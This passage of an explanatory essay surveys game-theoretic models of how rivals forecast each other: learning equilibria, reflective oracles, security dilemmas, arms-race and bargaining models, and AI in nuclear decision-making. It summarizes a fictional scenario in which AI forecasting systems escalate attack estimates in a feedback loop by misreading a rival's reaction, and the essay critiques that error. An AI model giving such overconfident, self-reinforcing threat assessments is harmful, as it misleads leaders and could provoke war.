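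The example works because the list is so short. If the players also consider "tit for tat," in which a player copies the other's last move, their best replies are no longer on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. When one player adds the rival's best strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its own best strategy. The rival's list may not contain this new strategy, and if the rival adds it, the rival's best strategy changes too. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it. Nachbar showed how hard this is for players who are open-minded in his sense.

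### Calibrated forecasts and correlated equilibrium

Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in 1997 that players can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium without a grain of truth. Their forecasts need only be *calibrated*, meaning that events forecast at, say, 30% happen about 30% of the time. If both players make calibrated forecasts of each other and always choose best replies to them, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *correlated equilibria*.

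Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. It is easiest to describe with a mediator, who draws a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only that player's part. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player learns nothing from their own instruction about what the mediator told the others.

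In the earlier game of chicken, a mediator could choose with equal probability whether both drivers yield, only Row yields, or only Column yields, and then tell each driver only their own action. A driver told to stand firm knows that the other will yield, and gets 4 by obeying instead of 3. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so obeying and disobeying both pay 2 on average. If both obey, the drivers never collide, and each averages about 2.67. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, they average 2 and collide in a quarter of encounters.

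Foster and Vohra's players have no mediator, but their shared history can coordinate them in a similar way. Row stood firm only when that was the best reply to Row's forecast. Row's forecasts were calibrated, so Column's behavior in the rounds where Row stood firm matched them on average. Standing firm was therefore also Row's best reply to what Column actually did over those rounds as a whole. The same holds for the rounds in which Row yielded, and for Column's choices, so neither player could have gained by systematically replacing one action with another, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

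A rival who knows a deterministic forecasting rule can always make its forecasts miscalibrated, but Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated against any rival. The result holds even for matching pennies, where the only correlated equilibrium makes all four combinations of heads and tails equally likely. But it concerns long-run frequencies, so two calibrated players may both have missed a pattern that would have improved their forecasts of the next round.

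### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoided the endless regress of two equals simulating each other with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program's chance of outputting 1 is above a given number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the chance exactly equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

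Letting the oracle randomize its answer when the two probabilities are equal prevents contradictions. Leike and colleagues described a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be false, as would any prediction about a person determined to defy it. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable.

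Holmes and Moriarty can each use a program that queries the oracle about which station would serve him better, given the other's program. If the oracle always sent Holmes to Dover, it would have to send Moriarty there too, and then Canterbury would be better for Holmes. The answers are consistent only if the oracle sends Holmes to Dover 40% of the time and Moriarty there 60% of the time. This matches the 1944 solution, even though neither program contains an instruction to randomize.

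Leike and colleagues used this device to build the kind of list that Kalai and Lehrer's players needed. It contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including those of ordinary computer programs. It also contains the best replies to beliefs about the list itself, so players who choose those replies always have a grain of truth about each other.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee equilibrium if players don't know what game they are in. In one example, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, the second always shows heads, and the first wins when the coins match. The first player wins two rounds out of three but could win every round by always showing heads. The second wins one in three but could win far more by responding to the first player's pattern. Neither tries anything else because each started out almost sure that any departure would mean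 earning nothing ever again.

Players can escape this trap with *Thompson sampling*. Each player draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by the player's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This produces enough experimentation for play to approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argued that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They then proved that players who choose the best reply to their beliefs, without Thompson sampling, converge to a near-equilibrium in any known repeated game. They found it surprising that such players end up using mixed strategies, since nothing requires them to randomize. Their convergence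 result doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose players don't know each other's payoffs.

These results show that equals can, in principle, hold consistent beliefs about each other. They are much weaker evidence about actual rivals, because all the players consult the same oracle, which picks one set of mutual expectations for everybody when several would be consistent. Two hostile governments have no shared oracle, and each may expect a different equilibrium, which is part of their difficulty.

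### Agents that also predict themselves

The players described so far forecast their rivals but treat their own choices as free. Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that forecast their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that a rival resembles it, perhaps because both are copies of the same AI model, and can then treat its own choice as evidence of what the rival will do.

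This matters most when two copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, both should defect, because neither can influence the other's choice. An agent of the new kind reasons that its copy will choose as it does, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*, in which the best action is the one the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. Critics prefer *causal decision theory*, in which only an action's effects count. They object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so defecting would earn the agent more whatever the copy did.

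Meulemans and colleagues defined an "embedded equilibrium," in which each agent does best given the real similarities between the agents, and a "subjective" version, in which each does best given the similarities it believes exist. They proved that their agents approach the subjective version if the agents have a grain of truth, but needed further conditions to prove convergence to the embedded equilibrium. They also built a prediction method that provides the grain of truth without a reflective oracle. The method gives more weight to simpler explanations, and therefore to worlds in which agents resemble each other, because two similar agents take less information to describe than two different ones.

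If the argument is sound, rivals that run on the same model have a way to cooperate that other rivals lack. How far the argument extends to systems with different developers and goals depends on how similar those systems are.

### Which equilibrium, and how soon

Players who learn to predict each other perfectly may still not cooperate. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike noted that his convergence result doesn't imply cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

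Good calibration is also compatible with very different outcomes. In the game of chicken, a mediator could also choose with equal probability among only Row yielding, only Column yielding, and neither yielding. A driver told to yield knows that the other will stand firm, so yielding is best. A driver told to stand firm faces even odds that the other will yield, and gains nothing by disobeying. This is therefore a correlated equilibrium too. The drivers collide in one encounter out of three, and each receives an average payoff of about 1.67. No correlated equilibrium of this game has more collisions, and the earlier one had none, so drivers with equally accurate forecasts could have very different accident rates.

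The learning results are more informative about how much error to expect than about when it will come. As Meulemans and colleagues noted, the limit on a learner's total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the truth seemed at first. A player who gave the rival's true strategy one chance in a million has a limit only twice as high as one who gave it one chance in a thousand. But a rival that plans to cooperate for 40 years and then attack looks exactly like a peaceful one until the attack, so a single large error can follow a long run of accurate forecasts.

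The oracle results give no useful timetable either. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but nobody running it can tell when its answers have become accurate. Learning from repeated play also helps little in a crisis that happens only once.

A further limit applies to rivals who deter each other. Leike and colleagues pointed out that players who learn an unknown game come to predict what happens along the path they follow, but not how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Hayek had similarly written that an equilibrium may depend on facts people have no chance to discover. Two states may each refrain from attacking because they expect devastating retaliation. Decades of peace can confirm their forecasts that the other won't attack first without showing whether the other would retaliate.

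## The view that forecasting a rival's hostility helps to bring it about

Since about 1950, historians, political scientists and economists have argued that fear can push rivals to arm or fight even when neither wants a conflict. In their account, a state that forecasts hostility takes precautions, the precautions alarm its rival, and the rival's response seems to confirm the forecast.

### The security dilemma

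The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to become safer make another less safe. Herz thought this arose wherever groups lived side by side with no authority above them. Each group acquires power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst." The result can be a *spiral*, in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears and prompt further precautions.

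The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same trap at about the same time. A government knows that it means no harm, so it can't see why its rival would fear it and takes the rival's precautions as a sign of aggression.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the stag hunt to explain how states that all prefer peace can fail to get it. A hunter may worry that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else in the group. If the hunter voices this worry, the others have more reason to expect that hunter to leave, and so more reason to leave themselves.

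Jervis also quoted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noted that the author never considered that neither might build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

Jervis thought the dilemma depends mostly on how much a state loses if it holds back while its rival arms. In the earlier stag hunt, a state caught unarmed gets 0, and it arms once it puts the chance that its rival will arm above one in three. If it were harder to conquer and got 1 instead, it would hold back until that chance reached one in two. States that can survive a surprise can wait to see what a rival does instead of acting on a forecast. Jervis contrasted Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for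 an aggressor to reveal itself before it responded, with Austria, which could not because it had strong neighbors on all sides.

### Schelling on surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined a homeowner with a gun who meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the homeowner may shoot because the burglar might, and the burglar may shoot because the homeowner might expect him to. Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow, even between two perfectly rational players, as each thought about the other's fears.

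In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake, and both sides know these chances.

If the chance is 20% on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back and the danger remains at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other does better to strike first. The more dangerous side knows this, so it attacks too. Fear doesn't gradually make Schelling's players more likely to attack, because its effect depends on a threshold of 50%. If both sides' chances are below 50%, fear adds nothing to the original danger, and if either side's is above 50%, war is certain.

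Fear did compound when Schelling assumed that it changed a side's chance of attacking directly, rather than its decision whether to attack. A nervous homeowner is one example, but he found a rational version in military warning systems. A state that grows more afraid of a surprise attack can order its forces to respond to weaker evidence. They will then miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms, which may lead them to attack by mistake. So as one side becomes more likely to attack, the other does too.

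As with the two arming states in the previous section, the process settles only if the product of the two responses is below 1. Suppose each percentage point of danger from B adds 0.5 points to the danger from A, and each point of danger from A adds 0.8 points to the danger from B. The product is 0.4, so the process settles. If an accident at one of A's bases adds one point to the danger from A, that danger will have risen by about 1.7 points in total once both sides have adjusted.

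Both sides would often gain from making their warning systems less sensitive, but neither can easily observe what orders the other has given. Schelling therefore suggested changes that a rival could see, such as making one's own forces worse at surprise attack or paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business without it.

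### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had already studied arms races as a feedback process between the world wars. Let x and y be the military spending of two states. Richardson described how fast each changes with two equations:

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's spending. The restraint terms a and b measure how much the burden of its own spending holds each state back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, or for goodwill if they are negative.

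The race settles if the product of the restraint terms, ab, is greater than the product of the reaction terms, kl. If y stayed constant, x would move toward (ky + g)/a, so each extra unit of y eventually adds k/a to x. Likewise, each extra unit of x eventually adds l/b to y. The product of these two responses is kl/ab, which is below 1 exactly when Richardson's condition holds.

If a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and both grievances are 10, spending settles at 20 on each side, whatever level it starts from. If k and l are 1.5 instead, spending grows without limit. If k and l stay at 1.5 but goodwill of −10 replaces each grievance, 20 is again an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If both states spend 21, spending keeps rising, and if both spend 19, it falls to zero.

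These states react to each other without forecasting anything. The political scientist James Fearon objected that models of this kind involve no decision-making. Richardson knew this, and said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. It is harder to tell whether people who do stop to think can avoid the same result.

### How a 5% chance of hostility can grow

A small change to the stag hunt shows that thinking ahead can make things worse. The payoffs are still 4 if both sides hold back, 3 for arming alone, 0 for holding back alone, and 2 if both arm. But each government also has a taste for arming, t, which its rival can't observe. This taste might come from a powerful arms industry or a leader's pride. If a government forecasts a probability p that its rival will arm, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) and arming is worth 3 − p + t, so it arms if t is greater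 than 1 − 3p.

Suppose t is equally likely to be anything from −0.9 to 1.1. The 5% of possible governments with t above 1 will arm even if they are sure that the rival won't, so a careful forecaster must put the chance of arming at 5% or more. But at a forecast of 5%, the 12.5% of governments with t above 0.85 will arm. Each side can work out that the other has reached this point, so the forecast rises to 12.5%, then to 24%, 41%, 66% and 100%, and analysts can reach that last figure by reasoning alone, before either side has bought a weapon.

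Now suppose t ranges from −2.8 to 1.2. Again, 5% of governments will arm whatever they expect. The forecast rises to 8.75% and then to 11.6%, but the steps get smaller and it never passes 20%. A forecast of 20% is self-consistent, because it leads governments with t above 0.4 to arm, and they make up 20% of the total.

The number of committed aggressors is the same in both cases, but arming is certain in one and has a one-in-five chance in the other because the remaining governments are more alike in the first. Each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers by 0.03 the value of t at which a government arms. When the range of t is 2 wide, this leads another 1.5% of governments to arm, so each rise in the forecast produces a larger one. When the range is 4 wide, only another 0.75% arm. The wider range also includes a fifth of governments that are so averse to arming that they wouldn't do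 it even if they were sure the rival would.

But similar rivals don't always amplify fear. If 5% will arm regardless and the other 95% all have t close to zero, those 95% will hold back until the forecast reaches about one in three, so the forecast stays at 5%. A border incident that briefly pushed it above one in three would lead almost all of them to arm at once. When governments are similar, the response function is steep around the point where most of them change their minds, and flat elsewhere.

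Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when a small chance of hostility makes an arms race certain. In their model, each government knows its own cost of arming, c, but not its rival's. A government that arms alone makes a small gain, and one that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a large loss, d. Governments whose cost is lower than the small gain will arm whatever they expect the rival to do. All the others prefer to stay unarmed if the rival does, and to arm if they are sure the rival will.

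Their "multiplier condition" requires that, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs no higher than c, multiplied by d, is at least c. A government that expects every government with lower costs to arm will then want to arm too, so the chain of arming never stops. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is then the only equilibrium, even if committed aggressors are extremely rare.

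Suppose the loss is 10, the gain from arming alone is 0.1, and costs are evenly spread from 0 to 8. Only 1.25% of governments will arm regardless of what they expect their rival to do, but the forecast passes 10% at the fifth step of reasoning and reaches certainty at the fifteenth. The forecast can stop rising before it reaches certainty if governments with low costs are rare enough, because each step then adds too few of them to lead others to arm.

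Schelling's players avoided this kind of chain because each knew exactly how tempted the other was to attack. Baliga and Sjöström's result requires uncertainty on both sides. If one government's high cost of arming were public knowledge, peace would again be an equilibrium, because the rival wouldn't have to wonder whether that government would arm out of fear.

### Whether talking can stop the race

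Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which rival governments' messages are informative even though nobody has to keep their word. Before deciding whether to arm, each government says either "dove" or "hawk." The result is surprising because every government, peaceful or aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim that it is peaceful.

They divided governments into three groups by their cost of arming. The "very tough" have the lowest costs and include all the committed aggressors. The "fairly tough" have somewhat higher costs, and the "normal" have the highest. Very tough and normal governments say "dove," while fairly tough ones say "hawk."

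| Messages | What the governments then do |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | Normal governments hold back, and very tough ones arm |
| Both say "hawk" | Both hold back |
| One says each | Both arm |

Very tough governments say "dove" because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Normal governments say it because most rivals are normal too, and saying "hawk" would lead to more arms races. Fairly tough governments say "hawk" because they care most about matching what the rival does. Saying it makes an arms race more likely, but it lets them know for certain whether the rival will arm.

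Without talk, very tough governments alarm fairly tough ones, which then alarm normal ones. Two "dove" messages break this chain by showing a normal government that its rival is not fairly tough, so it only has to fear the few very tough ones. If committed aggressors are rare enough, the messages cut the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero.

The result shows only that talk can work, because the same game has another equilibrium in which both sides ignore whatever they hear. The equilibrium in which talk works also depends on an odd convention, that two governments that call themselves hawks must both take this as a reason to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström didn't explain how hostile governments would come to share such a convention. They also pointed out that talk can't solve the problem of false alarms in Schelling's model, and won't help if striking first is so advantageous that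 each side would attack even a peaceful rival.

### When weapons deter and when they provoke

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguished two motives for starting a war. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a rival that intends to stay peaceful. The preemptive motive is what it would gain by attacking, rather than waiting to be hit, when the rival is about to attack.

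In the model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and a single attack ends the peace for good. If both know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last if it is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. More weapons make any war more destructive, including for the attacker, so in this case they always help to keep the peace.

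Chassang and Padro i Miquel then gave each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Neither group can be sure that the other's estimate is high enough to keep it peaceful, so the preemptive motive now matters too, however small the errors become. Between equally strong groups, peace can last only if its value exceeds F + W − S, where F is the payoff from launching a surprise attack, W the payoff when both attack at once, and S the payoff from suffering a surprise attack.

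With made-up numbers, suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to each group:

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | F + W − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| More | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Enough to destroy both sides | −19 | −19.5 | −20 | −18.5 |

Moving from few weapons to more makes a surprise attack less attractive. But it also makes suffering one much worse than fighting on equal terms, so each group has more reason to strike first. The total rises above 10 and peace fails. With enough weapons to destroy both sides, striking first hardly helps, so neither motive remains.

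Chassang and Padro i Miquel used this pattern to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct fighting between the superpowers and that semi-automatic rifles have fueled civil wars in Africa. They didn't test their model against data on either. The conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on their assumption that the advantage of attacking at the same time as the rival, instead of after it, shrinks to its minimum as arsenals grow. If one side came to believe that it could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, both sides would again have a reason to strike early.

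Inequality can also reduce fear, because a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker group gains little by launching one. Peace may then be possible where two equal groups would fight, provided that the weaker group keeps enough weapons to make conquering it unattractive. Even peacekeepers who arrive late can help, because they limit how much a group can lose by waiting. They help most where the victim of the first attack would otherwise keep falling further behind. *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), the published version of the paper, kept these conclusions.

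### Forecasts generated by AI

In the models above, governments become afraid by reasoning about each other. Johnson (2026) argued in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (*European Journal of International Security*) that generative AI could produce similar fears much faster. He used "synthetic foresight" to mean the simulations of a rival's intentions and of possible escalation that an AI system might show leaders during a nuclear crisis.

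He described three ways this could make a crisis more dangerous. If a system keeps generating unlikely paths to nuclear war, planners may get used to them and start treating them as realistic. A system may also turn an ambiguous act, such as a military exercise, into a confident judgment that the rival is hostile. The third danger is a feedback loop. One side acts on a simulated attack, the other side's system classifies this as preparation for war, and that side's response appears to confirm the simulation.

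Johnson's argument for these claims draws on research about intelligence failures and people's tendency to defer to automated advice. He also supported the claims with two fictional scenarios, which he developed with the help of ChatGPT and other language models. In one scenario, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American commanders raise alert levels and disperse aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91% chance of an American strike, and China mobilizes its missile brigades. Starfire raises its estimate to 95%.

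Starfire mistakenly treats China's reaction to the American alert as evidence of China's original plans. It should have estimated how likely China was to mobilize after such an alert even if China had never planned to attack. If mobilization was equally likely whether or not China had planned to attack, it is not evidence either way about those plans, although the danger that China will attack out of fear may well have risen. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but a system that updates automatically could repeat it within minutes.

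The scenarios show how such a loop could work, but they don't show how likely one is, since Johnson chose how strongly each side would react. He also cited a 2024 war game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations. This is some evidence against the fear that leaders will accept such recommendations without question. Johnson thought the delay was dangerous too, since a commander may need to act fast. But if both trusting the system and questioning it count as dangerous, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his argument.

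Johnson acknowledged that well-designed systems and institutions could encourage restraint. In a later article, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), he argued that the leader's way of thinking matters as much as the system, because flexible leaders and doctrinaire ones will use the same advice differently. Neither article measures how much a forecast changes what leaders do, and experiments in which AI models play the leaders can't measure it either.

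### Rivals who really are aggressive

One objection to all these accounts is that some governments do plan to attack. Forecasting their hostility doesn't create it, and failing to forecast it may leave their victims unprepared. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, states fight because they fear each other, so a government should reassure its rival. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it doubts that others will resist, so a government should be firm, since reassurance invites war.

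The response function slopes upward in the spiral model and downward where deterrence works. The view that forecasting hostility helps to bring it about is therefore a claim about frightened rivals, and it can be wrong about determined ones. Baliga and Sjöström wrote that their paper couldn't settle the debate because they had assumed that mutual distrust causes wars.

Watching whether a rival arms often doesn't settle the question either. In the worked example with the narrow range of tastes, every government ends up arming, although only 5% would have armed regardless. A state that sees its rival arm should therefore still put the chance that it faces a committed aggressor at 5%. With the wide range, 20% of governments arm, so the chance is 25%. But a government that can't imagine frightening anybody, like the ones Butterfield described, will conclude that any rival that arms is an aggressor.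 It will be wrong 95% of the time in the narrow case and 75% of the time in the wide one.

Which model applies may depend partly on how destructive fighting would be. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict would do fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it discourages the other's. So a government would have more reason to worry about spirals when both sides have weapons that favor a quick first strike, and about seeming weak when any war would be ruinous.

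Some precautions are useful against both frightened and aggressive rivals. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state would lose little if others cheated it, but would lose a lot if cooperation broke down for good. It could then trust a frightened neighbor without becoming vulnerable to an aggressive one. He thought this was most achievable where territory is easier to defend than to attack. Becoming stronger than everyone else doesn't solve the problem, because a state could use the same forces to exploit its neighbors, and they will arm in response.

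## The view that better forecasts make war between rivals less likely

War destroys lives and property. If two governments agreed in advance on how a war between them would probably end, they could divide what they were disputing to match that outcome, and both would be better off than if they had fought. People who hold this view blame wars on bad forecasts and think rivals who predict each other well have less reason to fight.

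### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when a settlement would spare them the losses of war. He thought accounts of the security dilemma usually left this question open. If a state foresees that its new weapons will provoke an attack, it should look for a deal. If it doesn't foresee the attack, it has miscalculated, and we still need to explain why the two sides didn't correct the mistake by talking.

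Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 60 to A, so it won't accept less than 60 in a settlement. If B thinks its own chance is 60%, it won't accept less than 50. Together they demand 110, which is more than the territory is worth, so no settlement can satisfy both.

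Now suppose both accept that A would win 55% of the time and B 45%. A then needs at least 45 and B at least 35, which leaves 20 to bargain over. Any division that gives A between 45 and 65 is better for both than fighting.

A deal can exist even when the forecasts differ. With these costs, one exists unless the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%. If war cost each side more than half the territory's value, even two governments certain of victory could find a division they both preferred to fighting.

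Fearon assumed that leaders don't enjoy gambling on war and that they can divide the prize or pay compensation for it. He thought this was possible in principle in most disputes, but conceded that nobody in 1870 would have proposed letting two princes take turns on the Spanish throne.

He also argued that fully rational leaders with the same information would make the same forecast. If their forecasts differ, each must know something that the other doesn't. He thought they don't share this information because each side gains by misleading the other. A government can exaggerate its strength to win concessions or hide it to win battles.

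Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria partly because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan had no good way to correct this forecast, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan's plan less likely to work.

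In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Governments can make their warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. But Fearon pointed out that such signals work because they create a real risk of war, so a government that uses one to improve its rival's forecast may start the war it was trying to avoid.

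### Whether both sides can expect to win

Rivals may not need to share their secrets to correct overconfident forecasts. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that each side can learn from the other's willingness to fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and both pay a small fee.

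If Alice rolls a 4 and thinks only about her own die, she should bet, because a 4 beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to two. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will agree only if he has at least a 4, and then Alice can't win. So she should refuse with a 4, and so should he. A 5 is now a bad bet too, because the other player will agree only with a 5 or a 6. If both agree only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so neither ever bets.

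Similarly, a government confident of victory should wonder what its equally confident rival knows. Fey and Ramsay proved that mutual optimism can't cause a war if both sides know that war is wasteful, if either can choose a settlement instead, and if it is common knowledge that war is about to begin. Something is *common knowledge* if both sides know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. The result also holds for leaders who make certain mistakes in reasoning, such as taking information at face value.

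Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected to the assumption that either side can choose a settlement. Fey and Ramsay had compared this assumption to a hotline on which a government can always make one more offer. Slantchev and Tarar showed that a state content with the status quo could then keep calling forever without conceding anything, and its rival, however strong, could never attack.

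They preferred a model in which the contented state makes one offer, and its rival either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A strong rival would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, but the contented state doesn't know which it faces. A strong rival will accept 60 or more, and a weak one will accept 20 or more.

An offer of 60 guarantees peace and leaves the contented state with 40. An offer of 20 leaves the contented state with 80 if the rival is weak, but leads to a war worth 20 to the contented state if the rival is strong. The low offer leaves the contented state with more on average if the chance that the rival is strong is below two in three. War therefore happens only if the contented state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the rival is strong enough to refuse it.

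Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as war by mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's model is closer to real crises, because a state can attack without the other side's consent.

In the model, better forecasts can also make war less likely without being perfect. Suppose the contented state correctly puts the chance that its rival is strong at 60%. It makes the low offer, and war follows 60% of the time. Better intelligence might let it divide these cases into some where the chance is 90% and others where it is 10%. It then makes the generous offer in the first group and the low offer in the second, which cuts the overall chance of war to just under 4%.

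If the original chance was 80%, however, the contented state was already making the generous offer every time, and there were no wars. With the same improvement in intelligence, it is sometimes 90% sure that the rival is weak. It then makes the low offer, and about one in 80 of all crises ends in war. In this model, better forecasts greatly help overconfident states but can lead cautious ones to take risks.

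Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that the causes Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If leaders could tell from the available facts that a demand would lead to war, they would usually demand less. So where hidden information is the only obstacle to a deal, a reliable forecast of war would lead the rivals to avoid it, and only wars that nobody could foresee would still happen.

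### Recognizing a peaceful rival

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the peaceful outcome of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem. But frightened states also don't know whether their rival wants peace. In work published from 1997 onward, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state that only wants security can show this through restraint that an aggressor would have to give up too much to imitate.

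Suppose a state could scrap the tanks and bridging equipment it would need for an invasion. A peaceful state would lose 2 units of value by doing so, because it seldom needs them, and an aggressor would lose 8, because it can't carry out its plans without them. If being trusted is worth 5 units to each, only the peaceful state will scrap them. A rival that sees this has good reason to lower its forecast of attack, which it wouldn't have if the state had merely called itself peaceful. Kydd interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's military concessions in the late 1980s as reassurance of this kind.

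The method depends on finding a gesture of the right size. An aggressor will copy one that is too small, and a peaceful state can't risk one that would leave it defenseless if the rival turned out to be hostile. In the example, if being trusted were worth 10 to an aggressor because it could later attack an unprepared victim, the aggressor would scrap its equipment too.

Deterrence also depends on what the rival forecasts, and accurate forecasts strengthen it only when the threat is real. Suppose a state would gain 20 by seizing an island if nobody retaliated and lose 100 if somebody did. It will hold back if it puts the chance of retaliation above one in six. If the true chance is 90% but the state believes it is 10%, a better forecast would prevent a war. If the defender is mostly bluffing and would retaliate only 5% of the time, a better forecast would encourage the attack.

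### AI as an aid to understanding a rival

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders understand an adversary's fears during a nuclear crisis. Because a machine's analysis is unemotional, it might suggest reasons for the adversary's behavior and ways to back down that frightened or angry advisers overlook. This could help governments that, as Butterfield observed, can't imagine that anyone would be afraid of them. But a plausible account of a rival's fears may still be wrong, and leaders have no easy way to check it during a crisis.

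Leo Keay argued in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article on the website of the London defense institute RUSI, that AI is more useful for mapping the paths a crisis might take than for predicting its outcome. Keay ran language models hundreds of times through scenarios such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival as a state was in danger. Exercises with human players suggested the same pattern.

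Mapping paths has an advantage when the rival will react, because it can show how the rival's behavior might change if one's own side goes on alert. The fictional Starfire system did not account for that change. But how often a path appears in a simulation depends on the model and the scenario. Keay said he wasn't trying to predict, yet his conclusion about when nuclear use is most plausible is a prediction and needs evidence from outside the simulations.

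In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considered AI in nuclear forces more generally. He defined strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first if both want to avoid war. AI might improve stability by detecting missile launches sooner and giving leaders more time to decide whether a warning is real.

Horowitz thought the effect would depend mainly on how confident states are in their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to hand risky tasks to an unreliable system, but a vulnerable state may be tempted to accept a less reliable system because it is faster. The same warning could therefore lead a vulnerable state to launch when a more secure one would wait.

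People also have to trust such systems to the right degree. Horowitz expected people to trust new systems too much at first and then, perhaps after accidents, too little. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers may ignore a system that correctly identifies a false alarm. He acknowledged that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely.

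### Wars that both sides can foresee

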